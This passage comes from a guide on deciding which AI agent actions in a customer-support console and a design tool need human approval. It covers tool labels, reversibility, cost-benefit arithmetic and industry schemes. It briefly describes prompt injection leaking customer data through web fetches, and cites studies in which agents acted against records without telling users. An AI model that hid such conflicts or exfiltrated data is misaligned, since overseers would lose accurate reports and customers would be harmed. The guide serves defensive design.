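| send_reply | No | Yes (disputed) | No | Yes (disputed) |
| summarise_selection | Yes (disputed) | Does not apply | Does not apply | No (disputed) |
| replace_selection | No | Yes (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | No |

The answers for draft_reply depend on what happens to text already in the reply box. Those in the table are for a console that adds the suggestion below that text. The tool then destroys nothing, but it isn't idempotent, because a second call adds a second copy. If the suggestion replaced the text, repeating the call would do no further harm, but the first call could delete a representative's half-written answer. Adding is the better choice, because deleting a duplicate is easier than rewriting a lost answer.

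Whether send_reply is destructive depends on which definition the maker uses. Under the protocol's wording, a tool that only adds things is not destructive, and an email adds a message to an inbox. OpenAI's guidance counts a tool as destructive if its results are irreversible or hard to reverse, which fits a sent email. The reverse can be true of replace_selection. It is destructive under the protocol's wording because it removes the original, but OpenAI's definition might not cover it if the designer can easily undo the change. The table has "yes" whenever either definition applies, because a needless approval request does less harm than a lost design or a wrong promise to a customer.

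The open-world label for send_reply is disputed because OpenAI's documents differ in emphasis. *Define tools* lets a developer treat a private account or workspace as closed, even if another company hosts it, and a support console might seem to qualify. The *Plugins* guidelines require the label for tools that interact with external systems or accounts. Applying the label is safer because the customer is outside the workspace and may forward the reply to anyone. According to Yao and colleagues, the command-line version of Codex skips approval for tools labelled as neither destructive nor open-world, so it could send replies without asking if a maker labelled send_reply that way.

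For summarise_selection, both disputed answers depend on where the summary is written. The table assumes that the selection goes only to the model that already runs the agent. If the tool sends it to a different outside service, OpenAI's guidelines require the maker to present the tool as a write action, even though the design file doesn't change. The protocol's definition of read-only doesn't cover disclosure, so a maker who followed only that definition could label the tool "read-only" and be formally correct.

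The last disputed answer is whether replace_selection is idempotent. It is idempotent if the inputs name a finished variant and a fixed place on the page, because repeating the same call changes nothing more. It isn't if the tool acts on whatever the designer has selected at that moment or generates a new design each time. In either case, the label only indicates whether a retry is safe, and the first call may still remove a day's work.

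### What the labels leave undone

The protocol describes all these labels as hints. A dishonest server operator can label a tool "read-only" and have it delete files. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a flag it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the maintainers required applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and left each application's developers to decide how much weight to give the rest.

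The maker of a support console writes both its custom tools and their labels, so the main danger is mislabeling a tool by accident. For tools from an unfamiliar outside service, the maker can safely trust a "destructive" label but not a "read-only" one, because a wrong "destructive" label leads to an unnecessary approval request, while a wrong "read-only" label can lead to the loss of a customer's records.

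Many outside tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. The tools came from 194 servers, of which 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools in July 2026 and found at least one label on 74%, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled all of them. Without that publisher, the share fell to 52.8%. The destructive label, which can be "yes" or "no", means nothing on a read-only tool, and only 12.9% of all 98,291 tools had one that applied.

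Even a correct label does not by itself stop an agent from taking a destructive action. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source applications and developer toolkits that run agents. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether the software asked the user for approval. Seven of those 39 asked even about ordinary calls, and the other 32 had no approval step by default. When the researchers ran some of the software with a note-deleting tool labelled destructive, one application and four toolkits deleted the note without asking.

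Server authors often don't require confirmation either. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. The developers of one mapping server left confirmation off by default because they expected applications to handle it. Toolkit makers generally leave it to application developers too. OpenAI warns developers that labels don't replace authorisation checks or confirmation for consequential actions.

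Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found no enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application followed the cautious defaults and asked about any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. But users would get many more requests. Among tools that the researchers' program had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which users were asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Accurate labels on harmless tools therefore matter too, because they let an application keep the cautious defaults without asking about every summary.

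### Proposals for richer labels

The four labels leave out much of what a maker needs to know. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the labels can't show how to reverse an action, whether it can be held back before it takes effect, or who can see it. Each label also describes only one tool, although a tool's risk can depend on which other tools the agent has.

Several proposals would add to them. Employees of GitHub and OpenAI wrote one, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps in their own products. According to the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, this proposal would label data in call results as private, sensitive or possibly malicious, and keep those labels as the data moves through a session. A support console could then detect that the agent was about to put a private record into an outgoing email.

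SEP-1862 (Tool Resolution) would let an application check the labels for a particular call before running it. The original reply_to_customer tool could then be labeled harmless in draft mode and consequential in send mode. That would remove one reason for splitting it, although administrators would still find it easier to set rules for two clearly named tools.

Neither proposal is part of the standard yet. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, listed both as drafts, and the group that reviews them can only make recommendations. The list of changes for the July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) included no changes to the four labels. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). On the regular schedule, a proposal must be final two and a half months before a release,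 which would be mid-January. A proposal that misses this deadline must wait for a later release, and the next one after March is due in September.

A company that runs both the application and the server doesn't have to wait for a standard field that records who sees a tool's result. The protocol lets it add one under its own name. Other companies' applications would ignore the field, but its own application could use it to tell a note for colleagues from one the customer can read.

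## Deciding whether an action needs approval

Once the inventory is accurate, the maker can take each tool in turn and answer six questions about it.

1. Does the call change anything, or send data anywhere? If it does neither, leave it free.
2. Does the result reach someone outside? If so, expect to require approval, because nobody can make a customer forget a message.
3. Can somebody undo the change, and if so, who and for how long? Without an undo, require approval unless the harm is trivial.
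4. Would anyone notice an error while the undo still works? If not, the undo doesn't count.
5. How much can one call affect? A change to many files or customers may need approval even if somebody can undo it.
6. Has the user already asked for exactly this? If so, a second request adds nothing.

This order saves work because the first question is enough to classify nearly every search and lookup, and the second identifies most of the calls that need a person. The maker should remove blocked actions before starting, since no answer to the six questions would make them acceptable. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends a similar sequence for the software to follow when a call arrives. The software refuses any action on a forbidden list, runs any action on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person, so a tool that the maker forgot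 to classify waits for approval.

### Changes and recipients

Most reads can run without approval, but some also send data out. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to an outside server, and a prompt injection can cause the agent to put a customer's details in that address.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tests a rule against data leaks on recordings of agents at work, some of them under attack. Under the rule, once an agent has read any data, every call that could carry data out needs approval, unless the maker has listed the destination as safe. In 29 recordings, a successful attack could be tied to one call. The rule would have held that call for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule based on reads and writes would have held it in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a web fetch as a possible leak. Across 1,209 ordinary recordings, the new rule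 would have required 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. The recordings come from one older model, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed today.

In the support console, search_tickets and read_customer only read the company's own records, so both can run without approval. If the maker later adds a web search, the agent will have both private data and a way to send it out, so the maker will need to answer the first question again.

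An action that reaches an outsider is harder to undo than any change inside the product. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts a change as reversible only if the software can restore the earlier state without outside help, and sending an email fails that test. Waghmare and Sufi put every deliberate delivery to an outsider in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) puts an external email in the second-highest of four risk tiers, along with sharing a file or moving a meeting in a way that notifies invitees. An unsent draft of the same email is one tier lower because it has not reached a recipient.

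An action that affects colleagues needs more oversight than one that affects only the user, but less than one that affects a customer. Under the rules in lecture slides from UT Austin, an agent may make a shared but reversible change, such as a draft proposal for new code, as long as colleagues are notified, but an email must wait until a person approves that exact message. A colleague who reads a mistaken draft can ask about it, whereas a customer may act on a mistaken email before anyone corrects it.

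### When an undo restores the situation

An undo command can restore the data and still leave people worse off. If a designer undoes a screen replacement after an hour, the old screen returns, but a developer who spent that hour building the new one has lost the work. Similarly, a representative may be able to delete a sent reply from the ticket, but the customer may already have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state: the software recorded that state completely, whoever made the change can restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version. If only an administrator can restore old versions of a design file, a change to the file meets the first condition but not the second. Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five classes.

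| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Run freely |
| Restorable | Putting back the recorded state, with all three conditions met | Run, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action that leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time |
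| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never run without a person's authorisation |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the "compensable" class to the "saga", a 1987 idea from database research for long transactions, in which a later step makes up for an earlier one that can't be exactly reversed. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's lamp order by mistake, the representative can place it again, and the lamp arrives a few days late. A maker has to check that any harm that remains after such a repair is limited, since the lamp might be out of stock when it is reordered.

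Fewer actions are restorable than it first appears. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. They had rated 31 of the 150 restorable in the draft, but Sufi gave only two that rating in the review. The two sets of ratings agreed on 75 of the 148 tools that Sufi rated. This shows that even the people who devised the classes can disagree about how to apply them, though the review was not an independent check. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could reverse it. A maker who writes down those assumptions beside each rating will find it easier to settle such disagreements.

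A software maker with hundreds of tools might have a model label them first. Yao and colleagues compared models' labels with those of human annotators. Whenever they disagreed about whether a tool was destructive, the model had labeled it destructive and the annotators had judged its action reversible or harmless. In that comparison, the models' mistakes would have led to unnecessary approval requests, which a person can correct later.

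Even a working undo can erase other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a later edit added text to another paragraph, and the researchers then reversed the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. Design tools need the same care, because an undo that restores the whole page to an earlier state also removes anything a colleague has drawn since.

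Recovery can also depend on details that the tool's maker doesn't control. The same researchers closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in plain text boxes, but Safari did not. None of the three restored it in a rich-text editor, which allows bold text and links. A console with a rich-text reply box should save drafts itself before letting an agent close or reload the page.

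Requiring approval doesn't make an action easier to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as depending on what the tool does and how difficult a rollback is in practice, not on who authorised the call. For example, a customer who receives a wrong reply is misinformed even if a manager approved it.

The interface should also show what its undo can and can't reverse. The system in *Task-State Governance* (2026) previews the steps it would restore before it rolls anything back, and marks the effects it can't reverse. In a support console, a sent reply would be marked this way, so the representative would know to write a correction.

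### Noticing the error in time

Undo helps only if someone notices the mistake. A designer watching the screen will probably see at once if the agent replaces a form and leaves out a field. If the agent does this on another page while the designer is at lunch, nobody may catch the error until the file reaches the developers.

An agent can't be relied on to tell the user when a request contradicts the records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on such requests. In one, the user asks the agent to deactivate an employee's account and says she has no projects, but the record shows one. The researchers also tested 13 of the agents on a version in which the action was reversible and the agent had a tool for restoring the account. Agents that had held back in the original version went ahead more often in this one. But of the 12 agents that acted against the record, 11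 told the user about the conflict in no more than half of the runs in which they did so.

Adding an undo may lead an agent to take more doubtful actions without telling anyone. The product's own code should therefore display a notice of each change, based on the tool call rather than the agent's account of it. A notice such as "Agent replaced 3 elements" with a restore button beside it would make the designer more likely to look in time.

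### The size of a call and the user's own request

Two equally reversible calls can differ greatly in how much they affect. If the agent makes a mistake while changing one button on one screen, a single designer sees it. If it makes the same mistake with edit_shared_component, the mistake appears in every file that contains the button, and dozens of people may work around it before anyone restores the original. The effect can also vary between calls to the same tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* assigns its tiers by the inputs of each call, so a narrow read and a bulk export through the same tool can get different ratings.

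Users seem to consider risk when deciding what to let an agent do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 55.1% said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards limited risky actions. Developers who limit what a single call can affect may therefore need fewer approvals, and users may be more comfortable with the agent.

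The sixth question can remove an approval request that seemed necessary from the earlier answers, but only if the user asked for the exact action. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) discusses the instruction "Reply to Dana's email about the budget and send it." Although the user has asked the agent to send the reply, the system withholds the sending tool until a separate step has confirmed the recipient, so that the reply can't go to a stranger through an accident or an injected address. The user also hasn't seen the text, and may not agree with what it tells Dana about the budget. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends tying each authorisation to a particular object, purpose and period, a standard under which "send it" authorises very little.

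When a representative reads a finished reply and clicks "Send", or a designer compares two versions of a form and clicks "Use this one", that click is the approval. A second "Are you sure?" window would only train people to click twice. Software makers can often get approval through a button the user was going to press anyway, provided the final text or design is on the screen at that moment.

### Comparing the loss with the cost of review

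The questions leave some cases open, such as a replacement that the designer can usually undo. For these, the maker can estimate whether approval saves more than it costs. Four quantities are enough to start with:

- *p* is the chance that a call is wrong.
- *L* is the average loss if a wrong call runs.
- *k* is the catch rate.
- *c* is the cost of one review.

Without approval, the average loss per call is *p* × *L*. With approval, the reviewer stops a share *k* of the wrong calls, so the loss falls to (1 − *k*) × *p* × *L*, but every call now costs *c* as well. Approval pays when the loss it prevents is larger than its cost:

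*k* × *p* × *L* > *c*

An undo reduces *L*. Let *H* be the full harm if nobody reverses the mistake, *R* the cost of repairing it, and *u* the chance that somebody undoes it in time. Then

*L* = (1 − *u*) × *H* + *u* × *R*

The value of *u* depends on how often designers notice a bad replacement in time and how often the undo then works. If those rates are 96% and 99%, *u* is about 95%.

The cost *c* includes more than the reviewer's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can ask a busy person a question. Its cost of asking is a fee for the answer plus the expected wait multiplied by the cost of each period of waiting. An approval request has both of these costs, plus the cost of redoing work when reviewers refuse calls that were fine, as they sometimes do.

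Similar calculations are older than today's agents. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a model chooses whether to execute, ask or refuse. The paper traces this choice to research on when a classifier should pass a case to someone else instead of deciding it. Classifier researchers can usually check afterwards whether passing a case on was right. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Magentic-UI* (2025) that agent developers lack such a clear signal, so developers will have to guess some of the numbers at first.

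### Four worked cases

The numbers below are invented, except for the catch rate of 0.136 in the second row, which comes from Anthropic's testers. Staff time costs $30 an hour throughout.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *k* | *c* | *k* × *p* × *L* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reply | 3% | $60 | 0.5 | $0.375 | $0.90 | Require approval |
| Send a reply, with careless review | 3% | $60 | 0.136 | $0.375 | $0.24 | Approval doesn't pay |
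| Draft a reply | 20% | $0.10 | 0.5 | $0.375 | $0.01 | Leave free |
| Replace a selection, undone in time 95% of the time | 10% | $2.05 | 0.8 | $0.067 | $0.16 | Require approval |
| Replace a selection, undone in time 99.5% of the time | 10% | $0.25 | 0.8 | $0.067 | $0.02 | Leave free |
| Summarise a selection | 5% | $4 | 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.10 | Leave free |

A wrong reply costs as much as the cracked lamp. Having a representative approve each reply before it is sent takes 45 seconds and costs 37.5 cents, but prevents 90 cents of loss on average. If representatives caught errors only as often as Anthropic's testers did, approval would prevent 24 cents of loss, which is less than the review costs.

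The second result doesn't justify letting the agent send replies freely, because each unreviewed reply would still lose an average of $1.80, nearly five times the cost of a review. The maker should instead improve the review or add another safeguard. Approval becomes worth its cost again once representatives catch about 21% of the errors. As another safeguard, the console could compare any promised refund with the order record before showing the reply.

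The wait for a reviewer can also change the result. If each minute of delay costs two cents in customer goodwill, approval is no longer worthwhile once the average wait exceeds 26 minutes. The wait is close to zero in a console where the representative already has the ticket open. An agent that answers tickets overnight may have no reviewer available, so its maker may do better to have it prepare drafts for the morning.

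Instead of requiring approval, the software could delay each reply and let the representative cancel it. Even if the delay took no staff time, representatives would have to cancel about 29% of wrong replies to match approval with these numbers. They may not manage that in 30 seconds if they have already moved on to the next ticket.

The agent gets one draft in five wrong, far more than in the first case, but a bad draft takes only 12 seconds to delete. Even if every draft were wrong, approval would prevent just five cents of loss per call. The more serious harm comes when a representative sends a bad draft, and that loss is counted under send_reply.

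**Replacing** a designer's work wrongly costs $40, or 80 minutes of lost work, if nobody undoes it in time. An undo takes six seconds, and comparing the two versions takes eight. With these numbers, whether to require approval depends almost entirely on *u*, the share of bad replacements that designers undo in time. Approval is worthwhile when *u* is 95%, but not once it passes about 98%.

The maker can therefore either require approval or make the undo more reliable, for instance by keeping the original beside the new version and marking what changed. Raising its reliability from 95% to 99.5% reduces permanent losses from one bad replacement in 20 to one in 200. The six-second repair assumes that nobody else has edited the page since the replacement. If a colleague has, *R* could be many times higher.

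**Summarising.** A summary doesn't change the file, but it can mislead. Suppose one in 20 omits something important, and a designer who relies on it wastes eight minutes, or $4. Checking a summary takes a minute, because the designer has to read the whole selection. Approval would cost 50 cents per summary and prevent ten cents of loss.

The table even overstates the benefit of approval here, because it assumes that the designer checks a finished summary. As with rewrite_selection, an approval request before the tool runs would leave the designer with nothing to check. If a client will make a decision based on the summary, the possible loss might rise to $100, and a check would then prevent $2.50. But that check belongs at the step that sends the summary to the client, because a designer who only wants a quick overview shouldn't have to go through it.

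The same formula gives the error rate below which a maker could stop asking for approval. With the first row's other numbers fixed, approving replies costs more than it saves once fewer than 1.25% of them are wrong. OpenAI advises relaxing oversight as confidence in the agent grows, which amounts to expecting *p* to fall. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. For an action with a loss of $6,000, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 8,000 before the maker could stop asking.

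### Where the arithmetic fails

An average catch rate doesn't show which errors reviewers catch. Suppose 30 of a thousand replies are wrong. Fifteen have an awkward tone, which costs the company $10 per reply, and the other 15 promise money it doesn't owe, which costs $110 per reply. The average loss is still $60 per error. If representatives fix the awkward replies and miss the false promises, they catch half the errors but prevent only $150 of loss, which is 15 cents per reply reviewed and less than the review costs. If they catch the promises instead, they prevent $1,650. Representatives may well fix the tone and miss the promises, because an awkward tone is easy to see and a false promise can look normal. A maker should measure how much of the loss reviewers prevent as well as how many errors they catch.

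Rare, severe harm is even harder to estimate because past experience gives so little information about it. For example, a reply might expose another customer's private records, at a cost of $200,000 per leak. If the agent has sent 5,000 replies without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700, and the average loss could be anything from almost nothing to $120 per reply. That uncertainty matters far more than which reasonable estimates of *k* and *c* are used. It is better to make the leak impossible or limit its size, for example by giving the agent access only to the records of the customer it is answering.

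The formula also treats each call as a separate event, but errors often come in groups. If the company's refund policy contains a mistake, the agent may repeat it to 200 customers before the first one complains. An attacker who finds wording that fools the agent will use it again. In both cases, last month's error rate is a poor predictor of this month's.

The calculation can leave out harm to third parties. Suppose the agent wrongly tells a customer that a warranty has expired, and the customer pays $150 for a repair that the company owed. The company's accounts show a saving. A maker who counts only the company's losses would conclude that nobody needs to review such replies, so *L* has to include what the customer loses. Even then, the formula allows a large harm to one customer if it saves enough seconds for everyone else. Some people would reject that trade regardless of the average,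 for example when a reply cancels a disabled customer's equipment order.

Finally, a law, a contract or a company's own policy may require a person to make a certain decision. The software's maker then has to provide for that review, even if it wouldn't otherwise be worthwhile. Adding an approval button may not meet the requirement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes counting an agent's work as approved by people only when the log shows that the approvals are substantive. A setting that requires approval doesn't meet this standard by itself, and two-second approvals of page-long letters presumably wouldn't either.

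### Why published schemes disagree

Several companies and researchers have published rules for which actions need human approval. They agree that actions that only read data usually don't need it and that irreversible actions do, but they disagree about many of the actions in between.

OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on factors such as whether it can write data, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automated check or send the call to a person. OpenAI gives no weights for these factors, so two software makers could reasonably rate send_reply differently. The tool moves no money and needs only ordinary permissions, but nobody can take back a reply once it is sent.

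AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has two pages of guidance that conflict over small changes. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read data without approval but requires one reviewer for low-risk writes. Payments, deletions and external communications need stricter approval, which might involve several reviewers or a separate channel. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets low-risk reversible actions run freely and medium-risk ones run while an operator is informed. Only high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Saving a private draft, for example, would need a reviewer under the first page but not under the second.

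The first page is security guidance, and in security work any write might be part of an attack. The second is about reliability, and it treats delays to routine work as failures too. A support console's maker can reasonably follow the second page for drafts, because a representative will read each one before sending it. AWS also asks for stricter approval of external communications, which makes most sense for agents that run in the background, where the reviewer may receive the request by email and know little about the case. A representative with the ticket open already has much of the context that AWS wants reviewers to have.

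GitLab, which makes a software development platform, sorts tools by whether they read, write or delete data. By default, according to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, reads run without asking, while writes and deletions need approval. These categories are easy to apply because they describe what happens to the data, but they don't account for who sees the result. A private draft and a message to a customer both count as writes because both create something. *Proactive Service Agents* separates the two by giving drafting and external communication their own levels.

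Glean, whose agents work across a company's other programs, requires confirmation even for drafts. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* defines a write as anything that creates or updates data in another system, and lists drafting an email as an example. The rule makes sense if what matters is whether an action changes something outside Glean's own product, since a draft in someone's mailbox changes a system that Glean doesn't run. In the imagined support console, the reply box and the agent belong to the same product, so a draft changes nothing outside it.

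Glean's rule is also weaker in practice than it sounds, because when an agent creates an email through Google or Microsoft, the confirmation doesn't show the email's content. The user approves a short description and can edit the email only afterwards. The user might notice that the draft is going to the wrong program, but can't check the wording before approving it. Glean lets an agent's builder turn off confirmation for steps that are safe to repeat, and drafting would be a good candidate.

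*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) puts drafts in a middle tier. The agent saves the draft and notifies the user, who has a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Roitman always requires approval for sending an email because it is irreversible. He also advises more scrutiny when the agent is unsure what the user meant or hasn't taken that kind of action before. Both conditions would raise *p* in the formula.

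Applied to a private draft and a message to a customer, the schemes come out as follows.

| Scheme | Private draft | Message to a customer | What mainly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, security guidance | One reviewer | Stricter approval | The kind of operation |
| AWS, reliability guidance | Free | Approval | Impact and reversibility |
| GitLab | Approval | Approval | Whether the tool reads, writes or deletes |
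| Glean | Approval, if the draft is in another system | Approval | Whether another system changes |
| Roitman | Notice, with time to cancel | Approval | Mainly reversibility |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Notice, if fully restorable | Approval | What somebody can restore |

Every row requires approval to send a message to a customer. The rows differ on whether the draft needs approval, but most of those differences disappear once the maker knows where the draft is stored and who can see it.

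The schemes also differ on tools that nobody has classified. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown tool as irreversible unless a trusted label shows otherwise. GitLab's documentation is less clear. According to it, GitLab asks before writes and deletions by default, but a tool with no rule at any level runs without asking. The feature is still in beta, and an administrator should test a new tool before assuming that GitLab will ask before running it.

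Sources also disagree about who or what should classify actions. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, is an agent that can operate a web browser. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, while uploading a file always is, so the user must approve uploads. Clicking a button is a "maybe", so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. AWS warns against relying on a language model that has seen the same untrusted content as the request, because hostile text could cause it to rate a dangerous action as safe. It wants fixed rules to make the final decision.

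Each approach suits the actions its agents can take. A click in a browser might open a menu or place an order, and a fixed rule based only on the type of action can't distinguish the two. In a console with separate tools for drafting and sending, the tool's name shows which one the agent is about to do, so fixed rules can handle nearly every call. If the maker let the agent click through the console's screens instead, it would have the same problem with ambiguous clicks as Microsoft's researchers.

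## The support console, action by action

A disputed charge uses most of a support console's tools. Suppose a customer writes that her card was charged $60 twice for one lamp and she wants one payment back. The agent searches earlier tickets and finds that she sent the same complaint yesterday from another email address. It then reads her account, which shows two orders for the same lamp placed forty seconds apart, so she probably pressed "Pay" twice. One lamp has arrived and the other is still in the warehouse. The agent summarises this for the representative and drafts a reply offering to cancel the second order and refund $60.

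So far the agent has changed only unsent text. It could now leave a note for colleagues, tag the ticket as a billing error, merge it with yesterday's ticket, issue the refund, send the reply and mark the case as solved. If a fault in the checkout page caused the double order, other customers will have the same complaint, and somebody may want to send them all the same answer.

The six questions give these verdicts for a console with all twelve tools.

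| Action | Verdict | Reason | When the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tickets | Free | Changes nothing | The agent gains a way to send data outside the company |
| Read the account | Free | Changes nothing, and the agent can't answer without it | The account belongs to someone other than the customer on the ticket (block it) |
| Summarise the ticket | Free | Only the representative reads it | The console saves the summary for colleagues, which makes it a note |
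| Draft a reply | Free | The representative can edit or delete it | Colleagues can see the draft and might send it |
| Add an internal note | Free, with a mark showing that the agent wrote it | Colleagues can question it | The note records a decision or a promise (approval) |
| Tag the ticket | Free for tags on an approved list | Most tags only sort tickets | The tag sets off an automatic rule (approval) |
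| Change the status | Approval for "solved", otherwise free | Solving a ticket may email the customer and takes it off the staff's list | Another status also triggers a message (approval) |
| Send the reply | Approval | The customer may act on it, and nobody can recall it | The reply only repeats text that staff have already checked |
| Issue a refund | Approval | The company may not get the money back | The amount falls within a limit set in advance |
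| Merge two tickets | Approval | It mixes two conversations and may show one person's messages to another | The console can separate them again, and one verified customer wrote both |
| Delete a ticket | Blocked | It destroys the record that would settle a dispute | None in ordinary support work |
| Reply in bulk | Blocked | One mistake reaches everyone, and a reviewer can't check every case | None, though the agent may draft the text |

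Merging tickets is riskier than it looks because the second email address might belong to the customer's husband. If the console copies everyone on a merged ticket into later replies, he will receive her billing details. The agent can't safely guess whose address it is, so the representative should ask her, which takes a few seconds.

Blocking deletion is stricter than some commercial advice. Fin (formerly Intercom), whose agent answers customers directly, recommends that an employee approve requests such as account closures and data deletion. Customers ask for these, and a company may have to comply, so they should have their own tool and approval step. An agent working on a billing complaint, however, has no reason to delete the ticket.

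For the bulk reply, suppose the checkout fault affected 200 people. Some have received two lamps, some have already had a refund, and a few meant to order two. Sending everyone the same reply promising $60 would be wrong for many of them. The agent can prepare a separate draft on each ticket, or a manager can use the console's mailing tool to tell everyone that the company is looking into the fault.

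### Notes that colleagues rely on

An internal note written by the agent can lead to a mistaken refund, even though customers never see it. If the agent writes "Duplicate order confirmed, refund approved" when nobody has approved a refund, the representative on the next shift may read the note and issue one.

Software may also read the note. According to Zendesk, auto assist, the AI helper in its console, uses all the public comments and internal notes in a ticket when it makes suggestions, including comments it generated earlier that a representative approved. A mistaken note can therefore reappear in a suggested reply. A representative who checks that reply against the note won't catch the mistake, because the reply is based on the note.

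An error in one ticket can also affect other customers. When auto assist finds no relevant procedure or help article, it may base a reply on similar solved tickets. If a representative sent a wrong answer and closed the ticket, another customer may later receive the same answer.

Requiring approval for every note would leave reviewers with less attention for replies. The console should instead treat observations and decisions differently. "Two orders, forty seconds apart" is an observation that a colleague can check against the account, so the agent may record it without approval. "Refund approved" is a decision, so the console should add that line when a person approves the refund. If the approval is stored in a field the agent can't edit, an incorrect note can still confuse a colleague but can't be mistaken for a manager's approval. The agent should also take amounts and dates from the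 order record each time it writes a draft, even if a note already gives them.

### Tags and statuses that trigger other actions

A tag can change how Zendesk handles a ticket. An administrator can have auto assist offer suggestions on tickets tagged `agent_copilot_enabled`, on tickets where its confidence is high enough, or on both. With both settings on, a tagged ticket gets suggestions regardless of confidence, so an AI agent could remove this quality filter from a ticket by adding the tag.

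A company's own automatic rules can make other tags trigger actions too. For example, adding a "fraud" tag might freeze an account. The console's maker should let the company's administrator list the tags the agent may add without approval, and require approval for the rest.

Marking the disputed charge as solved could do more damage than a wrong tag. The customer might get an automatic email saying her case is closed while her $60 is still missing, and she might ask her bank to reverse the payment. If the company refunds her as well, it pays twice. The ticket would also leave the representative's list, so nobody would be likely to notice the error while it is still easy to fix.

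Auto assist may suggest the "Solved" status even if the company's procedures never mention it. A representative has to approve that suggestion, because Zendesk lets administrators pre-approve only custom actions and action flows (fixed series of actions), and a status change is a standard action. However, a custom action can call any API (an interface through which programs control one another), including Zendesk's own, so an administrator could build one that changes the status and pre-approve it. Zendesk warns that such changes may interact with a company's triggers and automations, and that the connection may have more access than the representatives do. Someone assessing a console should ask which changes can happen without approval by any route, since the setting on the status tool covers only one.

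### Drafts that go out unread

The case for letting an agent draft replies without approval assumes that somebody reads each draft before sending it. Auto assist matches the tone and style of the conversation. If the representative is satisfied with a suggested reply, one click on "Approve" sends it, according to Zendesk's instructions for representatives. A well-written reply can make an error such as a wrong refund date easier to miss, because no clumsy phrasing makes the representative slow down.

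Filtering out weak drafts may make representatives less careful, because they seldom see a bad one, but the filter can still be worth having. Suppose it cuts the share of wrong drafts from 3% to 1%, and representatives relax so much that they catch one in ten of those instead of half. Wrong replies then fall from 1.5% of those sent to 0.9%. But nearly all the protection now comes from the filter, so the maker should no longer rely much on representatives to catch wrong drafts.

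Even a careful representative can't always check what the customer will receive. Auto assist can suggest a macro, a prepared reply that may include other actions. If the macro has an attachment, approving it sends the customer a file that the representative can't preview. On translated tickets, the representative sees the suggestion in their own language and the customer receives a translation. The representative can preview the translation but can check it only if they read the customer's language.

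The draft may also contain information the customer shouldn't see. An administrator can let auto assist use restricted help articles, and it may then base replies on them for customers who can't access those articles. The representative is the last person who could stop the disclosure, but may not know the article was restricted.

A console's maker can fix several of these problems before asking anyone to read more carefully. The console can check promised refunds against the order record, block attachments that the representative hasn't been able to open, and keep restricted articles out of the material for customer replies.

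A second confirmation is less promising. Zendesk has an optional draft mode for replies that representatives write themselves. In chats, it stops the Enter key from sending a message, which prevents a common accident. Zendesk says the mode also shows a warning when the representative clicks "Submit", but representatives who see a warning on every reply soon click through it without reading it.

### Why sending is different

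Two well-known cases show what can happen when an automated answer reaches a customer without review. The first began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares that day. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests after travel.

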